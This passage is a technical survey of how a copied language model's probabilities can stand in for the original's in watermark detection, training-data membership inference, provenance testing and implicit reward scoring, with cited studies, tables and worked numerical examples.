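Since a valid test does not need the right probabilities, several researchers have tried to improve the tests that use none. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2025) assumed only that the model's most likely token never has a probability above 1 − Δ, for a Δ that the user must choose, and derived the Gumbel score that works best against the least favourable distribution of that kind. Ma instead averages the likelihood ratio over many plausible next-token distributions. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if none of them resembles the real one, because human text gives evenly spread values of u regardless.

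In simulations, Ma measured how far each test's miss rate exceeded that of the best test under the same conditions. The largest excess was 0.8 percentage points for Ma's main test, 2.9 points for Aaronson's original score, and between 8 and 55 points for three published settings of Li, Ruan and colleagues' score. On real text from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, however, Aaronson's score had the lowest average miss rate.

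Lattimore also reports a disappointing result for a refined test, which replaces −log(1 − u) with 1/√(1 − u), up to a maximum value. Lattimore proves that the test is close to the best possible without a model when next-token distributions vary independently from position to position, but in brief trials on language data it did slightly worse than Aaronson's score.

How much power key-only tests lose by ignoring the model depends mostly on entropy. In Ma's experiments with 100-token texts and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, every key-only test caught less than a fifth of the watermarked texts at a temperature of 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.7. Recent Claude models always sample at a temperature of 1, so key-only tests may lose little on their essays, but code and short factual answers can have low entropy at any temperature.

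### Watermarks in the weights

A company that releases a model's weights cannot rely on a watermark added during sampling, because users run the model themselves and can skip that step. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead puts the watermark into the model's final layer. The modified layer uses the model's internal representation of the text so far to select a blend of several fixed green lists, then raises the logits of the tokens on them. Similar passages lead to similar blends. The developer publishes the marked weights and keeps the unmarked ones private.

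The test is the average over a text's tokens of

log(marked probability / unmarked probability),

so it needs two evaluators, one for each set of weights. On 200-token texts, OpenStamp caught at least 99 percent of watermarked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, without knowing the prompts. GaussMark, an earlier method that adds random noise to some of the weights, also works by comparing likelihoods.

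Bakshi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for an ordinary green-list watermark. On Wikipedia text, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, counting green tokens detected about 91 percent of the watermarked texts from each of two models, and the likelihood ratio detected over 99 percent. Unlike the count, the likelihood ratio has no known distribution for unwatermarked text. Its typical value depends on who or what wrote the text, so a developer has to set the threshold from examples and cannot give a p-value that holds for every source.

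An outsider who wanted to run OpenStamp's test would already have the exact marked probabilities, because the marked model's weights are public. They would still need the unmarked model. Querying the marked model doesn't yield samples from the unmarked one, so a copier has nothing to learn it from directly.

*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) examines what happens when users modify the watermarked model while the developer's two evaluators stay the same. The table gives the percentage of watermarked 64-token texts that passed a fixed threshold of log 100.

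| Change to the marked model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 85.4 |
| Storing the weights with 8-bit precision | 94.8 | 86.0 |
| Removing 30 percent of the weights | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| A short round of further training | 28.8 | 11.6 |

After the further training, the AUROC was still 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral. Most of the evidence remained, but too many scores had fallen below the fixed threshold. Scores dropped by an average of about 0.2 nats per token, or 13.5 nats over a 64-token text from Llama. Replacing the private unmarked model with an approximation could shift the scores just as much if the approximation's log-probabilities had errors of that size.

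Shekhar and colleagues also derive limits on the loss. At a given position, let d be the watermark's change to each token's logit and r the modification's change. The average evidence can move by at most

range(d) × tanh(range(r)/4),

where the range is the largest value minus the smallest. When r is small, the movement is close to the covariance between d and r, so evidence falls if the modification tends to lower the logits that the watermark raised. This approximation was accurate in practice. For the retrained Llama it predicted an average loss of 0.216 nats per token, and the measured loss was 0.211. The worst-case limits were much less useful. Shekhar and colleagues turned them into an upper bound on the chance of missing a watermarked text, and the bound came out at 100 percent in all eight cases, including the unmodified models.

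### Copies that learn the watermark

A copier who trains on watermarked replies may copy the watermark too. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) defines the usual kind of watermark as a function that takes the original next-token distribution, the preceding text and the key, and returns a new distribution. The copier sees only text drawn from the new distribution. If the provider always uses the same key, the watermark raises the probability of the same tokens each time a particular phrase precedes them, and the copy can learn this like any other pattern in the language.

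Bakshi and colleagues tested models trained in this way on green-list text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, they detected the watermark in 89 and 98 percent of the two models' continuations of scientific papers, and 93 and 99.8 percent of their continuations of book passages. After the Llama model was trained further on instructions, they still detected its watermark in 95 percent of news continuations at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but in only 9 percent of replies to instructions.

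A copy presumably learns the lists less well when more preceding tokens determine them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 lists to learn if one token determines them, and more than 10¹⁴ if three do.

A copy that closely matches the watermarked distribution must also carry evidence of the watermark. An inequality in Shekhar and colleagues' proof limits the change in average evidence to range(d) times the total variation distance between the two distributions. For a green-list watermark, range(d) is δ. With δ = 2 and g = 0.5, the original's text carries about 0.33 nats of evidence per token. At a position where the copy's next-token distribution is within 0.07 of the watermarked one, the copy's token carries at least 0.19 nats on average. The provider can therefore run the ordinary key-only test on the copy's output.

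The inherited watermark makes the copy a worse evaluator for likelihood-ratio tests, because the copy has learned the marked probabilities and the test also needs the unmarked ones. Suppose the original's g is 0.5 at every position and the copy has learned the marked value of 0.88. If a detector puts 0.88 into the green-list formula, a green token adds only 0.11 and a red one subtracts 1.89. A watermarked text of 200 tokens then has an expected score of about −26 instead of +66, and seems to have no watermark. Human text would score about −178, so a threshold based on known human texts would work in this simple case. When g varies between positions, the error varies too, and moving the threshold would not fully correct it.

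Someone with the key can correct the copy's probabilities for a green-list watermark. Dividing the probability of each green token by e^δ and rescaling recovers the unmarked distribution, apart from the copy's other errors. The Gumbel watermark can't be reversed this way, because the service always outputs the same token once the key and the preceding text are fixed. A copy that learned the watermark perfectly would give that token a probability of 1 and retain no information about its original probability. If the provider changed its key often enough, the differences between keys would average out, and the copy would learn something close to the unmarked distribution.

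## Can a copy's probabilities show what the original was trained on?

A copy's probabilities can reveal some of the original's training data, mainly texts that were repeated many times or belonged to a small collection used for fine-tuning. If a text appeared only once among billions in a large model's training data, even that model's own probabilities are weak evidence that the text was there, and copying can destroy that evidence.

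Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member). A novelist might want to know whether a chatbot was trained on a particular novel, or a hospital whether it was trained on a patient's record. An unrelated model can often replace the original in detection, but not in membership inference, because its probabilities don't depend on the original's training data. It can only help by showing how predictable the text is.

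### How membership scores work

Training makes the training texts more probable, so the simplest score is the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log-probability per token. An attacker (the usual term for anyone attempting this inference, whatever the motive) classifies the text as a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold. But some texts are easy to predict without training on them. A bland press release might have a loss of 1.5 nats per token under a model that wasn't trained on it, while an experimental novel might have a loss of 3.5 under one trained on that novel.

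*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to correct for this. One compares the model's score with the size of the text after file compression, since predictable text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability. Suppose two ten-token passages both have an average log-probability of −2. If the two least likely tokens are both at −8 in the first passage and both at −3 in the second, Min-K% with K set to 20 gives scores of −8 and −3, so the second looks more like training data. A successor, Min-K%++, first compares each token's log-probability with the average over the tokens the model might have chosen instead, much as Fast-DetectGPT does.

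A reference model gives a more direct correction. The score is then

log p(x) − log r(x),

where p is the model under investigation and r is a model that did not train on x. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models on data resembling the target's, about half of them with the text included. Suppose that a 200-token page of the novel has an average loss of 3.00 nats per token under the models that did not train on it and 2.98 under those that did, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.97, it lies 1.5 standard deviations from the first average and 0.5 from the second. With bell curves for both groups, the likelihood ratio is e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2), or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of membership.

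### How well the scores work on language models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of LiRA. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style reference models on web text. The target models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and saw each training text once, as is common in large training runs. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and showed no steady trend with model size. Doubling to 256 reference models improved the AUROC by only 0.2 percent.

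Repeated training on the same data made membership easier to infer. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. These results are for an attacker who can train over a hundred near-replicas of the target, which nobody outside the company could do for a commercial chatbot.

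Earlier papers reported that attacks using much less compute reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on language models. According to Hayes and colleagues, those tests often took their non-members from text published after the model's training cutoff. Such text differs from the training data in topic and vocabulary, so a score could separate members from non-members without detecting membership.

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) shows how strong such differences can be. In its test of BERT, an early language model, the members came from a collection of books and the non-members from a set of instructions published in 2024. The loss attack was right only 10.3 percent of the time. Reversing every answer would have made it right 89.7 percent of the time, so the score probably reflected the difference between books and instructions, not membership.

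Much higher figures are possible after fine-tuning. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of distillation in which a small model writes its own attempts at a problem and learns from the next-token probabilities of a teacher model that can see the reference answer. The members were the problems and answers used in this distillation, not the teacher's earlier training data. Across 15 small models trained on mathematics, medical questions or code, the loss on the reference answer gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, while the paper's own attack averaged 0.875.

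That attack instead scores eight new attempts at the problem, written by the target model. It compares the probability the target gives each token with the highest probability given by any of eight reference models. A token counts fully towards membership if the target's probability is higher, and slightly against it otherwise. In one experiment, only 7 percent of tokens counted towards membership. Most of the improvement came from the choice of text, since the best existing attack averaged 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied it to the same new attempts. A copy that exactly matched the original's probability for every reference answer would therefore lack most of the signal.

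### Whether the signal survives copying

The copy gets information about the original's training data only through the original's answers, so the best possible attack on the copy cannot beat the best possible attack on the original. Experiments are needed to measure how much weaker attacks on the copy are.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test, mostly on small models of images, shopping records and hospital records. Their one language model was a four-layer GPT-2 trained on 500,000 passages from Wikipedia. They trained the copy on other passages to match the original's full next-token probabilities. To attack the copy, they trained reference originals with and without each text, made a copy of each, and applied LiRA to the copies. On all four kinds of data, the attack was nearly as accurate on the copy as on the original for many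 training examples, though average accuracy fell.

Another attack aimed to infer membership without querying any model on the example in question. It used predictions on ten other pictures, only two of them of birds, to determine with 73 percent accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the original's training set. Many of the ten had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability the model gave to their being birds.

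A copier's collection of answers could therefore contain information about training examples that the copier never asked about. For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues point out that their results apply to model extraction. But they did not run the indirect attack on text, because it needed too much computing. Their image classifiers also returned a probability for every category, whereas a chatbot returns one sampled reply. On the non-text data, attacking the finished copy worked better than attacking the answers it had learned from. The answers contain at least as much information as the copy does about the original's training data, so training a copy seems to make that information easier to extract.

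Zhang and colleagues tested a case closer to a copied chatbot. They took 11,000 instructions with human-written responses and fine-tuned the originals (GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model) on one half. They trained the copies only on the other half, using six distillation methods. The plain loss attack had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.97 on the originals, while the strongest attacks on the copies reached between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

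One of the six methods trained the copy on the original's replies to the public prompts, which a customer could collect. On copies of OPT-2.7B, that method led to about 32 percent more correct identifications than the other methods at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original repeated sentences from its private data in its replies, so the copy trained directly on some of that data.

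The signal was still weak in absolute terms. Attacks on the largest GPT-2 copies caught an average of 7.4 percent of members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of non-members. The originals had also been unusually easy to attack because their developers had fine-tuned them on only 5,500 records. A copy would carry much less signal if attacks on the original reached an AUROC of only 0.6, as they did for many of the models that Hayes and colleagues pretrained.

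Cui and colleagues compared 12 pairs of originals and copies. Accuracy on the Llama pairs was close to 0.5 for both models, and the other pairs showed no consistent pattern. The team chose the thresholds at random and counted the original's training data as the copy's too, so the results don't show what passed from the original to the copy.

### What copying errors do to the score

When a copy replaces the original in the reference score, the copy's log error on the text is subtracted from the score, as in detection. In the novel example, membership lowers the loss by 0.02 nats per token, or 4 nats over a 200-token page. The standard deviation is the same, so exact probabilities would give an AUROC of 0.76.

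Suppose that the copy understates the log-probability of every 200-token page by 10 nats, or 0.05 nats per token. All the scores fall by 10, the attacker lowers the threshold by 10, and the AUROC is still 0.76. Now suppose that the error averages zero but varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 10 nats. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 4 to √(4² + 10²), or 10.8, and the AUROC falls to 0.60. The second case is more realistic, since LeBrun and colleagues found that a copy's errors grow as texts become less probable.

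Averaging over many texts can recover a signal of this kind. If a publisher compared 1,000 articles that might be in the training data with 1,000 similar articles that could not be, the difference of 4 nats would be more than eight times its standard error. The two sets would have to be truly similar, though, or the comparison would have the same flaw as the early tests.

Averaging over many pages does not help if the copy's error depends on whether a page was in the original's training data. A copy that has learned the original's general style but none of its memorization of particular pages will understate the log-probability of training pages by 4 nats more than that of other pages. This cancels the 4-nat gap between the two groups in the original, so their average scores are the same and the AUROC is 0.5 however many pages one scores.

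Using copies of reference models in the attack removes another part of the error. If every copy's probability for a page is off by the same amount, the reference copies have the same error and it cancels, leaving only the part that varies between copies.

A copy's probabilities can lose all signal of what the original was trained on even when the KL divergence between the two models is small, because the original may almost never generate any of its training texts.

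### What samples alone can show

Ordinary samples contain some evidence of membership. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles, after inserting some test texts 12 times each. They had the model write a synthetic dataset of the same size. The attacker saw only this dataset and used it to train a 2-gram model, which predicts each token from the one before. The attacker judged that a test text had been in the fine-tuning data if the 2-gram model gave it a higher probability than similar models built from reference datasets did.

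The 2-gram model is a copy learned from samples, though an extremely crude one. The table compares its AUROC with that of an attack using Mistral's own probabilities.

| Inserted texts | Reviews, own probabilities | Reviews, samples | News, own probabilities | News, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews or articles | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual generated texts | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.996 | 0.654 |

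On the reviews, using samples to identify a text that appeared 16 times in the training data was about as easy as using probabilities to identify one that appeared twice. The samples hardly ever repeated a long phrase from the inserted texts. Identification from samples relied on small changes in how often pairs of tokens occurred together.

Meeus and colleagues also varied how improbable the inserted texts were. As the texts became less probable, the attack that used the model's probabilities kept improving, because the model had to memorise them individually. The attack that used samples eventually fell to an AUROC of 0.5, because the model almost never wrote anything like them when asked for a review. This result illustrates the problem with KL divergence, since the texts that were easiest to detect from the original's probabilities left the least trace in the samples a copier would learn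 from.

An attacker who can still query the original can also submit the beginning of a text and see how the model continues it. Lu and colleagues found that replies to such queries leaked information about whether a text was in the training data, even when the replies contained only text.

### Passages memorised word for word

If a model will recite a passage, delicate comparisons are unnecessary. The standard test is to give the model 50 tokens from a suspected training text and check whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead use the chain rule to compute the probability of the exact continuation, which takes one pass through the model. They count a passage as memorised if that probability is at least 0.1 percent.

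This threshold is higher than it may look, because the 50 tokens need a typical probability of about 87 percent each to reach it. At 1 nat per token, the passage's probability would be e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

Cooper and colleagues moved this test through 200 books in steps of 10 characters, using 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and would write out an almost perfect copy of the latter from its first few words. Samples are enough to detect memorisation this strong, but detecting weaker memorisation can take far more of them. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 test passages. If each has a probability of 0.1 percent, it takes an average of 1,000 draws to see a passage once, or 27 million draws for the whole book.

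Ordinary copying errors would do little harm to this test. If a copy understated each token's log-probability by 0.05 nats, a passage with a true probability of 0.5 percent would come out at 0.04 percent. That is below the threshold but still about 10¹⁸ times the probability the passage would have at 1 nat per token. The test depends mainly on whether copying transfers the original's memorization of the passage.

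A copy's probabilities seldom show what the original was trained on, according to Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia 12B, the original, on a million web texts. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter copy on the original's next-token probabilities for the same texts, and a baseline model of the same size directly on the texts. The original had memorised 1,955 texts that the baseline had not, and the copy had memorised 18 of these, about 0.9 percent.

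Another copy, trained only on text that the original wrote, inherited 50. Even that setting was more favourable than a real copier's, because Borkar and colleagues prompted the original with the first 50 tokens of each training text, and a copier who doesn't know the training data would rarely use those openings. However, the copies were much smaller than the original, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger copies leak more.

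A copy may also have memorised a passage from the training data of the model it was built on, rather than from the original. Someone who built a copy of a commercial chatbot by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B would find that the copy had memorised *Harry Potter*, whether or not the chatbot's developer had ever used the book. The copier can check for this by comparing the passage's probability before and after fine-tuning. Only an increase could have come from the original, and even that might reflect a general change in style.

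A model's failure to recite a text is not evidence that its training data excluded the text. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90 percent chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

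A developer may suspect that a rival's model is a modified version of its own. Fingerprints and planted phrases require preparation before training, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a record of the order in which the developer's model saw its training texts. The test relies on models remembering recent texts slightly better than earlier ones. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

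The developer scores a sample of its training texts with the suspect model and computes the rank correlation between each text's log-likelihood and its place in the training order. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, later texts should tend to score higher. Otherwise, any correlation is due to chance, because the developer randomly shuffled the texts. The p-value is therefore exact whatever the texts contain. The test also needs no texts from outside the training set, so it avoids the problem that spoiled the early results on membership.

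The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use many texts. On more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Subtracting the log-likelihood under an independent reference model cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. The test also showed, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that a Pythia model popular with researchers was probably trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented.

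The test works with rough probabilities. It still gave low p-values when the suspect model returned only text and the researchers estimated token probabilities from a single query. An estimate that crude would be useless for one document, but the errors average out over many documents.

Someone could use a copy of a closed chatbot to test whether the chatbot descends from an open model, by checking whether the copy's probabilities for the open model's training texts correlate with the order in which that model saw them. If that order was random, the copy's errors are unrelated to it, so they can weaken a true match but cannot produce a false one, provided that the copy itself did not start from the open model or a descendant of it. With 160,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is four standard deviations from zero. If copying reduced the correlation to 0.001, the same confidence would take 16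 million texts, which a modern training set could provide. It is uncertain whether any of the correlation would remain after copying, because the experiments on derived models used fine-tuned versions, which start from the open model's weights. A copy made by querying the chatbot would have to pick up the order of the training data from the chatbot's replies.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested for descent from a piece of text alone. They repeated the last part of a model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checked whether the text was unusually probable under the real model compared with these retrained versions. With models of 3 million parameters, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value with 640 tokens was 0.0014. A copy would be a poor substitute for the real model in this test, because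 the retrained versions differ from the real model only in the order of a small share of the training data, and a copy's errors would probably be larger than the differences this causes.

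## Can a copy's probabilities serve as a reward score?

One can compute a reward score from a copy's probabilities, but the standard formula also needs a second model that the copier usually cannot get. Even the original's exact probabilities are an unreliable guide to quality. Someone who can still query the original can instead prompt it for a written verdict, which requires only samples.

### What a reward score is for

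A reward score is a number that measures how good an answer is. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists its main uses, which include choosing the best of several answers, filtering training data and training other models. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

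The score usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If answer A scores 3.0 and answer B scores 2.2, people should prefer A 69 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

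### The reward implied by preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the trained model's own probabilities contain a reward.

Suppose a developer starts with a reference model p₀ and has a reward r(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x. The developer looks for the model π that maximises

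(average of r(x, y) over answers from π) − β × KL(π‖p₀).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Now define a new distribution,

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the developer's objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖p*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals p*. Training that fully succeeds therefore ends at p*. If the original, p, is the result of such training, then taking logarithms gives

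r(x, y) = β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between them.

Suppose β = 0.1 and answer A has a log-likelihood of −120 under the original model and −150 under the reference model. Preference training raised A's log-likelihood by 30 nats, so A scores 0.1 × 30 = 3.0, leaving out the prompt term. If answer B has log-likelihoods of −90 and −112, it gained 22 nats and scores 2.2. A scores higher because it gained more from preference training, even though B is far more probable.

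A copier therefore needs p₀, the model from before preference training, as well as p. Queries to the chatbot return samples only from p, and companies that sell access to a chatbot rarely offer p₀. Even someone who stole the chatbot's exact weights would not have p₀. When Rafailov and colleagues did not have the reference model for a set of preference data, they trained a stand-in on the preferred answers, which they said reduces the mismatch with the true reference model.

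A copier who built the copy by fine-tuning an open model could subtract the open model's log-likelihood instead. The result would reflect how the original's writing differs from the open model's, whether the difference comes from preference training, pretraining data or a formatting style such as frequent bullet points. The formula also assumes that the original was trained by optimising a single reward with a KL penalty, but current chatbots go through several kinds of training.

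### How copying errors reverse a ranking

Suppose the copier has the exact reference model, but the copy understates A's log-likelihood by 6 nats and overstates B's by 5. With β = 0.1, these errors lower A's score by 0.6 and raise B's by 0.5.

| Answer | True score | Copying error | Score from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 2.2 | +0.5 | 2.7 |

The ranking flips, and the predicted chance that people prefer A falls from 69 percent to 43 percent. The ranking can flip only if the two errors differ by more than A's lead of 8 nats. If the copy had understated both log-likelihoods by 50 nats, the ranking would have stayed the same.

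An ordinary copy will often correctly identify which of two texts from the original the original finds more probable. On 500-token texts, the errors in log probability of a copy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token had a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats. If the errors follow a bell curve, the copy will misorder two texts whose log probabilities differ by 8 nats about 4 percent of the time.

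Errors matter more when someone picks the best of many answers, because the top-scoring answer is likely to be one that the copy overrates. Suppose 100 answers have true scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the copying errors are independent with the same standard deviation. If both follow bell curves, the top-scoring answer will appear to be about 3.5 above average but will actually be only 1.8 above. With exact scores, the best of the 100 would be 2.5 above average.

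Training amplifies errors further, because the optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). Training another model on the true scores with β = 0.1 would raise the odds of A against B by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Training it on the copy's scores would lower them by a factor of e³, or about 20.

### Reading a reward from one model alone

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a way to do without the reference model. In their Nanjing University paper, *Generalist Reward Models*, they claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, and that it can be read from the logits.

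Their argument borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. It treats a token's logit as an estimate of all the reward that will follow from choosing that token. Subtracting the value of the position that the token leads to leaves the reward for the token itself. When one adds up these rewards over a whole answer, the values of the intermediate positions cancel, and the total is

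α log p(y | x) + V(x),

where α is a constant and V(x) depends only on the prompt. So for two complete answers to the same prompt, the theory simply prefers the one with the higher log-likelihood.

In the example, that is B, at −90 against −120, while the DPO formula prefers A. The two methods disagree because Li and colleagues assume that the training text shows near-optimal behaviour, in which case a common answer is a good one. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to doubt this: a language model should learn about a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert it half the time. Log-likelihood also favours short answers, because it falls with every token.

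Li and colleagues tested a weighted log-likelihood rather than the plain one, giving later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence the rest of the answer. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, the weight falls by 7 percent per token until it reaches 3 percent after about 50 tokens. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the tested score differs from the one in the formula. *RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark, computes the method's score as a discounted sum of log-probabilities in which the first ten tokens of a long answer carry about half the weight.

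The table shows the percentage of RM-Bench pairs that each method ranked correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The first four rows use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last two are trained reward models.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hardest pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Ask if the answer is good, read the probability of "yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
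| Ask which answer is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Ask for a score from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 57.7 | 44.2 |
| Skywork, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The method's average score matches the best trained reward model's, mainly because of its result on chat. It does only slightly better than guessing on mathematics and code, and no better than guessing on the hardest pairs.

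The instructions placed before an answer also affect its score. Li and colleagues had the model score answers meant for four audiences. It ranked academic answers correctly 76.9 percent of the time when instructed to judge by academic standards, but only 30.4 percent with instructions about entertainment. Someone scoring answers with a copy would have to choose these instructions, and the copy might respond to them differently from the original.

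Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a frozen version of the same model as the grader. The trained model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They suggest that a large model could train a smaller one this way, but the experiment used no separate teacher. They warn that a model trained on its own reward may reinforce its own biases.

One of their theorems applies directly to copying. If the original judges a pair of answers by this formula and the copy judges the same pair, their stated chances of preferring the first answer differ by at most

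α × H × ε / 2,

where H is the length of the answers in tokens and ε is the largest log error on any token after any beginning. With α = 1 and 500 tokens, the limit means something only if ε is below 0.004 nats. The copy that gives "thermostats" a hundredth of its true probability has an ε of at least 4.6, and a small KL divergence puts no limit on ε at all.

A step in the proof is more useful than the theorem. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is at most one quarter, so the stated preference can change by at most a quarter of the sum of the two score errors. For answers A and B this limit is (0.6 + 0.5)/4, or 0.275, and the actual change was 0.26. Using the limit requires knowing the copy's errors on the particular answers being compared.

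### A faithful evaluator can be a poor judge

The DPO formula can score answers incorrectly even with the exact original model and the exact reference model. To isolate the formula's effect, Razin and colleagues compared it with ordinary reward models. They trained each of six small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) twice on the same preference data with the same loss function. In the explicit version, an added layer turned the model's internal representation of the whole answer into a score. In the implicit version, the score was β log(p/p₀).

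The table gives the share of new pairs that each version ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 0.971 | 0.972 |
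| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit version was about 11 points worse on ordinary chat, and on mathematics from another collection it fell almost to the level of guessing. However, it was 10 points better when a model trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that advantage to future work.

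They attribute the losses to surface cues, the particular words in an answer rather than its meaning. In a small experiment, they gave models prompts asking whether the model agreed with various statements, and trained the models to prefer four handwritten answers that agreed over four that disagreed. Both versions learned this perfectly. When the researchers rephrased the answers, the explicit version still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit version was right only about 2 percent of the time.

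The implicit version's result is so far below 50 percent because of how it learns. Its score can rise only if the model makes the preferred words more probable. Next-token probabilities must sum to one, so making "Yes" more probable as an opening takes probability from other openings, possibly including "Absolutely", which fits in the same place. Making "No" less probable can likewise raise the probability of other ways to disagree. The explicit version learns from the internal representation, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing.

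Some researchers had suggested another cause. An implicit reward model can also write answers, so it may have to learn to write good ones before it can recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3 percent of new pairs, compared with 98 percent for the explicit model, but it could not write any correct routes.

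The formula shows how this is possible. To score every correct answer at least 0.8 above every incorrect one with β = 0.1, the model needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. If that total starts at one in a billion, it can still be below one in 300,000 afterward.

Making the copy more accurate would not fix the original's mistakes about paraphrased answers, because even a perfect copy would reproduce them. Explicit reward models are not fully reliable either. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five good ones and found that they still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The reward models also favoured the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of the answers.

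### Grading a student token by token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher grades them. An early paper by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), cited in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), describes this in its subtitle as learning from self-generated mistakes. In ordinary distillation, the student sees only the teacher's answers, so it never learns to recover from errors the teacher would not have made.

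When the teacher's probabilities are available, they can grade every token. With p for the teacher and s for the student, a common form of the grade is

log p(token) − log s(token).

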